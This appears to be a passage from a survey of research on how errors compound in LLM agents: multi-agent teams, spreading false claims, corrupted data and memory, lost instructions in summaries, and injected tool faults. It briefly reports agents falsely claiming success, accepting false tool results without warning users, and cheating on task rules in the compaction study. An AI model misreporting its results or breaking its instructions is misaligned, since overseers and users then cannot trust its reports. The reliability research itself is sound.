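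The paper also measures the extent to which runs look sound while going wrong. It scores whether each action was permissible at the time, then subtracts the accuracy of the agent's implied picture of the world. The result would be 1 if every action were valid and the picture entirely wrong. It was between 0.62 and 0.68 in the airline task and reached 0.857 for intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants. The GAIA figure may be inflated because it compares those conclusions with the final answer, which an agent halfway through a question could not yet have reached. The airline result is more convincing and suggests that a monitor that only checks whether each action is allowed could miss most of the problems.

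Errors did not always persist. In the household task, agents left wrong states with probability 0.97 and correct states with probability 0.82, so neither lasted long. Song and Cai conclude that their evidence does not support a universal critical regime like that of a sandpile, and that simple persistence explains part of the pattern. In the text, they do not name the models they ran, so the figures are hard to apply to any particular agent.

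### Teams compared with a single agent

Dividing work among several agents shortens each agent's part, but it adds handoffs at which errors can spread. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return.
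- In a *decentralised* team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to one another.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. The results below show a single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team of agents was used instead.

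| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

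The runs explain the extreme results. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, the work divided naturally. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The team solved 63.1% of the tasks.

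Kim and colleagues report giving all systems the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average, but other figures in the paper suggest that the budgets were not equal in every sense. A single agent could take at most 10 rounds of reasoning and action, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from additional work rather than the team's structure. The losses in planning are more notable because the teams may have done additional work there too.

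### The amplification factors

The paper's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

Kim and colleagues define two measures of amplification. The *task-level* factor is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The *trace-level* factor, which is the source of the 17.2 and the 4.4, is an estimate of how much extra computational work results from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the logs. They put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3 without listing it by architecture. It can also be calculated from the average success rates that they report:

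| Architecture | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Only the independent team falls within the stated range. The other three failed about as often as a single agent. These are averages, and results varied by task, but even in planning, the worst case, the independent team failed only 1.9 times as often as a single agent. In financial analysis, the centralised team failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent.

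The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. A team of these agents also took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, so it is unclear how it could have the most extra work from poor coordination.

A third set of figures supports the idea that checking helps. Kim and colleagues found 22.7% fewer factual errors, on average, in architectures where an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work. Independent teams made 4.6% more than a single agent. Review was much better at catching some errors than others. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, whereas accumulated numerical error fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. Hybrid teams introduced a new problem, coordination failures, in 12.4%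 of cases. The hub formula leaves out these failures, as well as the turns that checking takes away from the task.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict success from the model's ability, the task and the measures of coordination. Its cross-validated *R*² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations held out of the fit. A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination therefore add very little, and the trace-level factor has no significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.658).

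The regression was better at selecting an architecture than at predicting success, and it selected the right one in 87% of held-out cases. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, it selected a hybrid team for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time.

One practical rule from the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their stricter statistical test does not really support that description. The term that represents the ceiling, an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, does not remain significant in that test. The success rate by itself does, which shows that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well. In a separate check, the threshold correctly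 sorted 15 of 16 pairs of models and benchmarks. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions such as the office tasks, where decentralised teams gained 5.6% over a single agent that already solved 62.9%.

### The spread of a false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, plant a single false claim in a group of agents and track whether it passes from one agent to another, which comparisons of success rates do not show. An agent *adopts* the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. For example, an agent that installs the wrong version of a software library has adopted a false claim about the required version, even if it never repeats the claim. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

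Their mathematical model resembles those for infectious diseases. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim in round *t*. In every round, each agent that holds the claim passes it with probability β to each agent that reads its output, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)] × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

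where the product runs over all agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it from at least one source.

Xie and colleagues fitted this model to groups with four communication patterns. By the last round, the claim had reached 100% of agents in a star, where all messages pass through a central agent, and 98% in a mesh, where agents communicate directly with one another. It reached 92% in a layered chain and 82% in a chain with extra links between agents at the same level. The probability of passing on the claim was lowest in the mesh, at 0.37 per round, compared with 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. The claim still reached nearly every agent in the mesh because each one received it from several others.

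In a hypothetical group of five agents that all read one another, a claim that starts with one agent (20% of the group) would reach 49% of the group after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. These figures use the values fitted to the mesh (β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025).

Agents rarely corrected false claims. The fitted δ ranged from zero in the star to 0.025 in the mesh, and even at 0.025 an agent would hold a false claim for 40 rounds on average. These values include every way an agent might drop the claim, from checking it against a source to no longer mentioning it.

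In the model, a false claim also dies out before it spreads widely if βρ is less than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly the network's connections feed back into one another. If *n* agents all read one another, ρ is *n* − 1. For the group of five, βρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. No recovery rate could offset that, since δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Agents would have to become much less willing to accept claims. If half of those holding the claim dropped it in each round, for instance, β would have to fall below 0.125. Checking a claim before using it is therefore more effective in this model than reconsidering it later.

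The condition is less informative for a chain. Nothing feeds back in a strictly one-way chain, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts that the claim will eventually die out. But the claim can still pass from the first agent to the last before then, and a chain usually delivers its result when the last agent finishes.

The fitted curves follow the data closely, but a model with two adjustable parameters can reproduce many rising curves, so the good fit is limited evidence for the mechanism. The assumption that each message is an independent attempt to convince the reader is also doubtful. Three agents that repeat a claim from the same source provide no more evidence than one, although a reader may treat them as three confirmations. The experiments do show that agents in these groups rarely rejected the planted claim on their own. Xie and colleagues report that adding software that tracks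 where claims come from and intervenes in the messages kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

A central agent made matters worse in this study but reduced factual errors in the work of Kim and colleagues. The two results are compatible because an orchestrator that compares its workers' answers can remove an error before it spreads, but one that has accepted a false claim sends it to all the agents. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the orchestrator has evidence besides the messages it receives.

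### From planted errors to ordinary work

Researchers can plant errors in a model's history to measure their effects, but they also choose how many errors to plant. An experiment in which half the earlier answers are wrong can therefore measure how a model reacts to such a history, but not how often one arises.

Song and Cai compared how well artificial stress and naturally occurring trouble predict failure. In the puzzle, they put agents under increasing amounts of artificial stress, and the amount predicted almost perfectly which runs would collapse, with an AUROC of 0.979. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In the shop task, they used signs of trouble that arose naturally early in the run. The AUROC fell to 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. An effect that dominates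 a controlled experiment can therefore be one weak influence among many in more realistic work.

Planted errors may also be harder or easier to recover from than natural ones. The running-sum task gives a model no sign that its total is wrong, whereas a programmer's mistake often produces an error message or a failed test. The experiment would therefore underestimate how well agents recover in software work, though perhaps not in research or office tasks, where a false statement in a report produces no such signal. But a random wrong number is easier to recognise than an agent's own mistakes, which tend to be plausible.

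Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning outside their own task by reading descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in an online shopping task and 48% in a text-based household task resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until success was impossible. The percentages are rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a run was correct, which is one reason they built a task with exactly one right answer per turn.

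## Experiments with deteriorating data

An agent that reasons perfectly can still go wrong if the data it reads is wrong. Developers knew about this problem before language-model agents existed. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health care and agriculture in India, Africa and the United States. They introduced the term *data cascades* for chains of harm that begin with poor data and become visible later, often after a system is in use. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one.

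In those projects, a cascade ran through the work of many people. An agent can go through a similar sequence in minutes, because it reads data, acts on it and saves new data within one run. Experiments can measure how much harm a given amount of bad data does, which interviews can't.

### How bad data enters a run

Bad data can reach an agent by at least six routes. All six can also mislead a model that only answers questions, but its error stays in an answer that a person can reject. An agent may act on the error and save the result where later steps will read it. These examples are invented:

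| Route | Bad data | A model that only answers | An agent that acts and saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale record | Last year's price list | Quotes an old price | Sends invoices at that price and copies it into customers' accounts |
| Missing field | An order without a delivery date | Guesses a date | Books a courier and saves the guess as the agreed date |
| Conflicting sources | Two addresses for one customer | Picks one | Overwrites the other, which hides the conflict |
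| Wrong retrieved passage | Another country's refund rules | Misstates the rules | Rejects valid claims, which later serve as precedents |
| Lossy summary | "Don't contact the supplier" is missing | Suggests contacting the supplier | Contacts the supplier |
| False memory entry | "The program passed its tests" | Repeats the claim | Releases the program and records it as tested |

Saving a result can also destroy the evidence needed to correct it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a data-analysis tool that returned a plausible amount for the wrong store, while the source table still had the correct one. An agent could find the error by rereading the table, but if it had already overwritten the correct amount with the wrong one, the table would match the tool's output.

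Some errors pass through many later steps without growing. In one case from *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, a faulty intermediate table caused the next table to show a company's total spending as 35,000 instead of 25,000, and the average per account was also 40% too high. In another case, an agent left out two required sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which invalidated everything it did afterwards.

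Stale data seems to be particularly harmful. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents identical faulty tool responses. All five did worst when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. On those tests, the best agent passed 29 of 40 and Llama passed 13. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave the 2011 census figure, even though the tool's response included the year.

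*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) compared several kinds of damaged memory across models from six providers. Stale entries lowered scores by 32 to 58 points. On matched cases, the drop was 12 to 14 points larger than for missing entries and 31 to 63 points larger than for conflicting ones. The scores are proxies for task success, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. One plausible reason for the ranking is that a gap or a contradiction is visible in the data, whereas a stale record looks complete.

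### A write-back loop

Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product every week, and an agent forecasts demand and orders stock. The product has two stock records by mistake. The warehouse books every delivery to the original, so the duplicate always shows zero. Each week, the agent orders 20% more than its forecast because the duplicate shows the product as out of stock. It then saves the order quantity as that week's demand and uses it as the next forecast.

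| Week | Forecast | Order, saved as demand | Actual sales | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 144 | 100 | 144 |
| 3 | 144 | 173 | 100 | 173 |

After three cycles, the forecast is 73% too high (1.2³ − 1), although the duplicate adds only 20% each week. The shop has ordered 437 units and sold 300. If the agent had saved actual sales as demand, the forecast would have stayed at 100 and the surplus would have been 60 units instead of 137.

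Deleting the duplicate after week 3 would not correct the forecast. The agent would order 173 units in week 4, save 173 as demand, and repeat this every week after. If the duplicate had existed only in week 1, the forecast would have stayed at 120. Write-back alone makes an error persist. The error grows here because the duplicate adds to it every cycle. An agent that deducted unsold stock from its orders would do less damage.

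*Amplification* here means that the loss grows faster than the corruption that causes it, so doubling the corruption more than doubles the loss. Experiments on bad data differ in how much of the agent's loop they include, and many end after a single answer.

### Corrupted search results and tool output

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how corrupted passages affect a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model received three retrieved passages per question, and Fasolino corrupted up to three of them by changing names or numbers or inserting a "not". Of the questions it had answered correctly with clean passages, the model got 0.4% wrong with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

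The first altered passage raised the failure rate the most. If each altered passage had an independent 35.7% chance of misleading the model, the failure rates for two and three would be 59% and 73%, close to the measured values. The results show no sign of amplification, although the test had only 37 distinct questions and wide margins of error. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and it was right more often with no passages (83.7%) than with clean ones (77.6%), so the experiment mostly shows what happens when a model has to rely on the passages it is given.

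Agents can reject false tool results, but they often accept them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them false but plausible results from three tools. The models adopted the false content in 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from another model's summary of a document and 35.5% when it came from a program that did arithmetic. Even when a model could answer correctly on its own, false search results changed its answer in 56.4% of cases. Absurd results had less effect, but models still adopted the answer 12.6% of the time when search results named "11" or something equally unrelated as the German chancellor.

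Models seem more likely to accept a wrong calculation when it comes from a tool. Six models adopted false arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when a tool supplied them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. For web searches, the source made almost no difference. The conditions also differed in whether the model had tools available, so the source may not be the only cause.

Yang and colleagues then combined two tools, so that an agent had to retrieve a fact and use it in a calculation. With correct results, six models answered more than 98% of the tasks correctly. When both results were false, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%. The models adopted each false result about 50% to 60% of the time. If the two failures were independent, between 18% and 23% of the runs would avoid both. Two independent failures could therefore explain the steep fall without a cascade.

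### Repeated editing of a document

Documents can carry errors from one task to the next even if the agent starts each task afresh. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. A model had to make a change and then reverse it, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would restore the original. Ten such round trips made 20 edits. Each edit was in a new session, which ruled out self-conditioning, where a model reacts to its earlier mistakes in the conversation.

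All 19 models damaged the documents. The last column shows what would have remained after 20 edits if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Similarity to original after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

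On average, damage accumulated without accelerating. Every model preserved more than it would have at a constant rate of damage, and the loss continued to slow in a longer test, where GPT 5.4 was at 58.7% after 100 edits.

The average hides much of what happened in individual runs. Most round trips did little or no harm, and at least 80% of the total loss came from the few that lowered the score by 10 points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs and GPT 5.4 in 55%. An averaged curve can also flatten because fragile documents break early, just as tasks of unequal difficulty make the hazard in METR's data appear to fall. A flattening average therefore can't rule out that loss accelerates in a single document.

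Laban and colleagues describe the effect of document size as snowballing. For GPT 5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after 2 edits and 3.6 points after 20. But the loss grew only about fivefold over ten times as many edits, which is less than proportional. Irrelevant files are a better candidate for amplification. Removing them improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after 2 edits and 6.3 points after 20. But a difference of 0.4 points is too small to give a reliable ratio, and for GPT 5.1 the benefit only doubled, from 3.3 to 6.5 points.

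Basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not prevent the damage. The four models tested with tools did about 6 points worse on average after 20 edits than without them, although a more sophisticated harness might do better. Python files were an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. In other fields, the strongest models mostly altered content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it. Readers are probably less likely to notice an altered figure than a missing paragraph.

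### Instructions lost in summaries

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested what gets lost in *compaction*, when a model summarises a full context and continues from the summary. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not inspect. Three rules forbade them to copy the original program, build a wrapper around it or use the internet. The prompt stated the rules only once, so after a compaction they stayed in context only if the summary repeated them.

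On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness explicitly prompted the models to keep constraints. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, and nothing restored a missing rule. Across all compactions, the summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

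Compacting their contexts more often barely affected how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did at the tasks. Their goals were fixed, and their work was in files that they could read again. A benchmark that scores only the finished work can therefore fail to detect that an agent has lost a rule about how to do the work. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to compaction. It scored 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers when it had to compact at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

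The experiment doesn't show that forgetting a rule made agents break it. The agents that cheated began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already cheating may have little reason to repeat the rule.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The resulting summaries omitted 19% of these instructions. They omitted only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can't recover an instruction to leave a file alone by reading the code, as it might with a half-finished feature.

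Harnesses can reduce this kind of loss by storing instructions outside the context. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes a ten-day run in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result despite 47 context resets. After each reset, the agent read its goals, standing decisions and current state from files. There was only one run and no comparison group, so the result shows only that an agent can work through many resets.

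### Memory that stores errors

Experiments on long-term memory come closest to the stock example, because an agent's output from one task becomes its input for another. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rules for saving past runs. Their agents answered questions about hospital records, predicted a car's path and classified network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored examples and retrieved the most similar ones for every new task.

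| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Correct runs only | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents tended to reproduce the outputs of similar past tasks, so a saved run that was wrong became a bad example for later ones. When the agents saved every run, their performance stayed flat or declined over time. Their performance improved when they saved only correct runs, but this required known answers, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have. Having a language model approve runs was an imperfect substitute, and in the driving task it led to worse performance than saving nothing.

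A memory may also be correct when the agent saves it and become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task in a simulated office service and then a similar task after an unannounced change, such as a reversed priority scale. The documentation gave the allowed values but not their meaning. Agents without earlier experience succeeded in 63% of the final tasks. Experience that was still valid raised this to 100%, but outdated experience lowered it to 23%.

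More outdated experience made the problem worse. In a version with complete documentation, where the final task depended on information from an earlier one, success was 46% after one outdated task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, it stayed at 97% or higher. Most of the drop came with the first outdated task, because the agents had largely stopped checking the documentation after a single success.

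Nearly all the agents that failed reported success. When agents first used the outdated method but then read back what the service had stored, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Xu, Yin and colleagues found that evaluations can hide the problem. When they wrote the earlier task's history themselves and included this kind of check, agents copied it, and success rose from 46% to 88%.

Errors in memory can survive the deletion of the original entry. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes *error reproduction*, a loop in which an agent derives a false rule from past runs, follows it in new runs and then derives the same rule again from those. Similarly, in the stock example, deleting the duplicate record left the inflated demand figures in place.

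To limit the problem, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou kept records of past runs but discarded each general lesson after one use. This did better than storing both records and lessons in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On simulated science tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 30.6% of the time with this method, 7.2% with everything stored and 9.4% without memory. The method also adapted its use of past runs to each task, so discarding lessons may not explain the whole gain. The researchers found associations between old and new lessons that are consistent with errors being passed on, but they do not claim that errors must grow from one round to the next.

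Agents can also keep the evidence behind a lesson. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to the agent following a stored item. Linking each lesson to the run it came from let the agent check and revise it. This reduced memory-induced failures from 6.5% to 4.5%, and the agent did 10.7 points better on average than without memory.

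These experiments show that stored errors can lower later performance, but none demonstrates amplification. Xiong and colleagues let agents save their errors but did not set the share of wrong records, while Xu, Yin and colleagues varied the number of outdated tasks but measured performance on only one task afterwards. A direct test would plant different amounts of false data, follow each agent over many cycles, and compare agents that save their results with agents that don't.

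### Whether stronger models notice bad data

Newer models are much better at preserving data. In the editing experiment, GPT 4o retained 14.7% of the data after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, retained 71.5%. This shows progress in avoiding new errors, but not necessarily in noticing existing ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether models notice false data. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave two Anthropic models false tool results while they solved mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for the smaller model, Haiku, and to 81.5% for the larger one, Sonnet. Each model had fewer than 30 corrupted trials, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

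In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, larger models were usually better at resisting false results, though not with every tool. A model's ability to do a task without a tool was a poor predictor of whether it would resist false results. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted false results 60.4% of the time and Muse-Glimmer-30B only 4.9%. In a smaller test, four more capable models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted false search results about half the time.

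Models sometimes recognise a conflict and give the false answer anyway. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong calculation, their stated reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and often included the correct value. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted a false search result or calculation warned the user. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations and from 75.4% to 70.0% for searches.

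## Experiments with tool failures and unfamiliar conditions

Stale or false data can mislead an agent even when all its tools work. Tools also time out, website buttons move, and companies change their rules, often after developers have finished training and testing the agent. Researchers study such disruptions through *fault injection*, in which they deliberately break or alter something during a task and compare the result with undisturbed runs.

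### Three kinds of disruption

A model learns from examples to estimate P(*y* | *x*), the probability that action *y* is right when the agent observes *x*. The estimate is well supported only where P(*x*) was reasonably high, meaning that similar situations were common in training. A disruption can therefore take an agent outside what it learned in three ways.

The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), can change while the right action for each situation stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies one such case, where a tool's interface changes after deployment but its function does not. The effect depends on whether the model learned what a command does or only which name usually works. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) distinguishes the two by renaming commands and rejecting the old names.

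When the rules change, the same input can call for a different action. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an account under review for referral abuse. The category "No Violation" has four points, and "Misleading Ad Copy", which calls for closing the account, has three. Under the old rule the highest score wins, so the agent should take no action. An amended rule gives priority to the closure category, so the agent should now close the account, although the facts are the same. The account data don't show that the rule was amended, so the agent has to learn this some other way.

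When an event has no precedent, P(*x*) was close to zero in training, so the training examples provide almost no information about the right action. Experiments can only approximate such events, because the designers have to think of them first. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of commercial models. Most experiments therefore compare disturbed and undisturbed conditions without establishing how rare such disturbances were in the model's training data.

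### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A model's probabilities rank the available answers against one another but do not measure how closely a situation resembles the training examples. For example, a very simple classifier adds up its evidence into a score *z* and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 2 gives 88%. If an input has the same features at three times the usual strength, the score is 6 and the probability 99.8%, even though the classifier was never trained on anything like it. Language models are far more complex, but they also convert scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, with no share reserved for situations unlike the training examples.

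An agent's confidence can stay high after a page redesign, a rule change or an unprecedented event. A redesigned page may contain a decoy button with all the features of the right one. An agent that has not read a new rule sees the same input as before, so its confidence does not change. In an unprecedented event, the model still has to divide its probability among the actions it knows.

Agents can be overconfident even in ordinary conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. All the models were severely overconfident on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement. Most models' ratings on these tasks did not help identify which ones had failed. The models' confidence matched their success rates better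 on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants.

Those tests did not change the conditions between training and use. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence estimates became less accurate outside the familiar domain. Other methods estimate confidence from a model's internal states or its behaviour during a run, but further training can alter both. According to *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026), how well these methods work after such training is an open question.

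An agent's own actions can lead it into increasingly unfamiliar situations. Suppose a redesigned form leads an agent to click "Duplicate order" instead of "Next". The page now shows two open orders, a situation that appears in few training examples, so the agent's next action is more likely to be wrong. If it then deletes the original order, the situation is even less like those it has practised. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound describes the worst case of this process.

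Errors can also build up slowly. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed the finances of a simulated company for 132 months, and most failures came between months 40 and 60, when outside conditions worsened. Before then, the human player had built up more than $150 million in cash, while most agents still had about the $15 million they started with. Their earlier decisions had left them little cash to absorb losses. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, which accumulated $100 million and survived.

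### Altered web pages and changed rules

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested changed inputs and changed rules on the same tasks. They built 10 websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on the original sites and six altered versions. In one version, clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time. In two others, some controls required a double click instead of a single one, and one of these two versions displayed a notice about it. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results:

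| Version of the site | Checkpoints passed | Steps used (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 62 |
| Hidden and decoy elements in the page code | 50% | 64 |
| Distorted layout | 46% | 64 |
| Random action failures | 46% | 67 |
| Pop-up windows | 43% | 73 |
| Double click required, with a notice | 31% | 87 |
| Double click required, no notice | 26% | 91 |

The new double-click rule lowered scores far more than the altered appearance did, and on average the notice recovered only about 5 of the 28 points lost. The notice helped Claude Opus 4.5 more, which passed 39.0% of checkpoints with it and 28.9% without. Computer science students passed every checkpoint in every version, and the double-click rule added less than one step to their average of seven. But the alterations were not matched for severity, so the results don't prove that changed rules are always harder than changed inputs.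 All the models date from 2025.

Newer models also struggle when rules change without notice. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on sequences of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications. The models could keep notes from one task to the next. The researchers made 26 unannounced changes, for instance to rules, permissions or the location of records. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.0 out of 100 over all tasks but 39.1 on the first task after a change. The two scores cover different sets of tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. The notes are more direct evidence that the models missed changes. After the first affected task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of what had changed.

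### Repeated and reworded tasks

An agent that fails a task during a disturbance might have failed it anyway, so researchers need to know how much its results vary without one. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of successful attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that succeeded or failed with equal probability would average 0.2 over five attempts, so low scores slightly overstate consistency.

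Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Agents mostly chose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much an agent's results vary between runs by comparing the state in which it left files, bookings or accounts. Two runs of the same model on the same task, without an injected fault, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the most consistent model and 41.7% for three others. A researcher who uses only one fault-free run for comparison could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a fault.

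Agents' results also vary with the wording of a request. When Gupta (2026) paraphrased tasks and inserted irrelevant details and corrections in *ReliabilityBench*, the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Rabanser and colleagues used more casual rewordings, with typos and abbreviations, and found large differences between models. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, while on GAIA an agent that reads a question slightly differently may choose another search strategy and base all its later steps on it.

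### Fault rates and persistence

A "20% fault rate" can describe very different experiments. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its rate to each eligible step, so at 20% an agent has an 89% chance of encountering at least one fault in ten such steps. Kraishan instead injected a single fault per run.

Rabanser and colleagues also set a fault rate of 20% per call, and most models did almost as well as they did without faults. But their published fault-injection code retries a failed call up to three times on the agent's behalf, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran as that code describes, a fault reached the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the chance of at least one fault in ten calls was about 19%. Nine-tenths of the faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts and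 refused connections. The near-perfect scores are therefore little evidence of how agents perform when their tools fail often or return wrong results. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests cover only a limited part of what happens in deployment.

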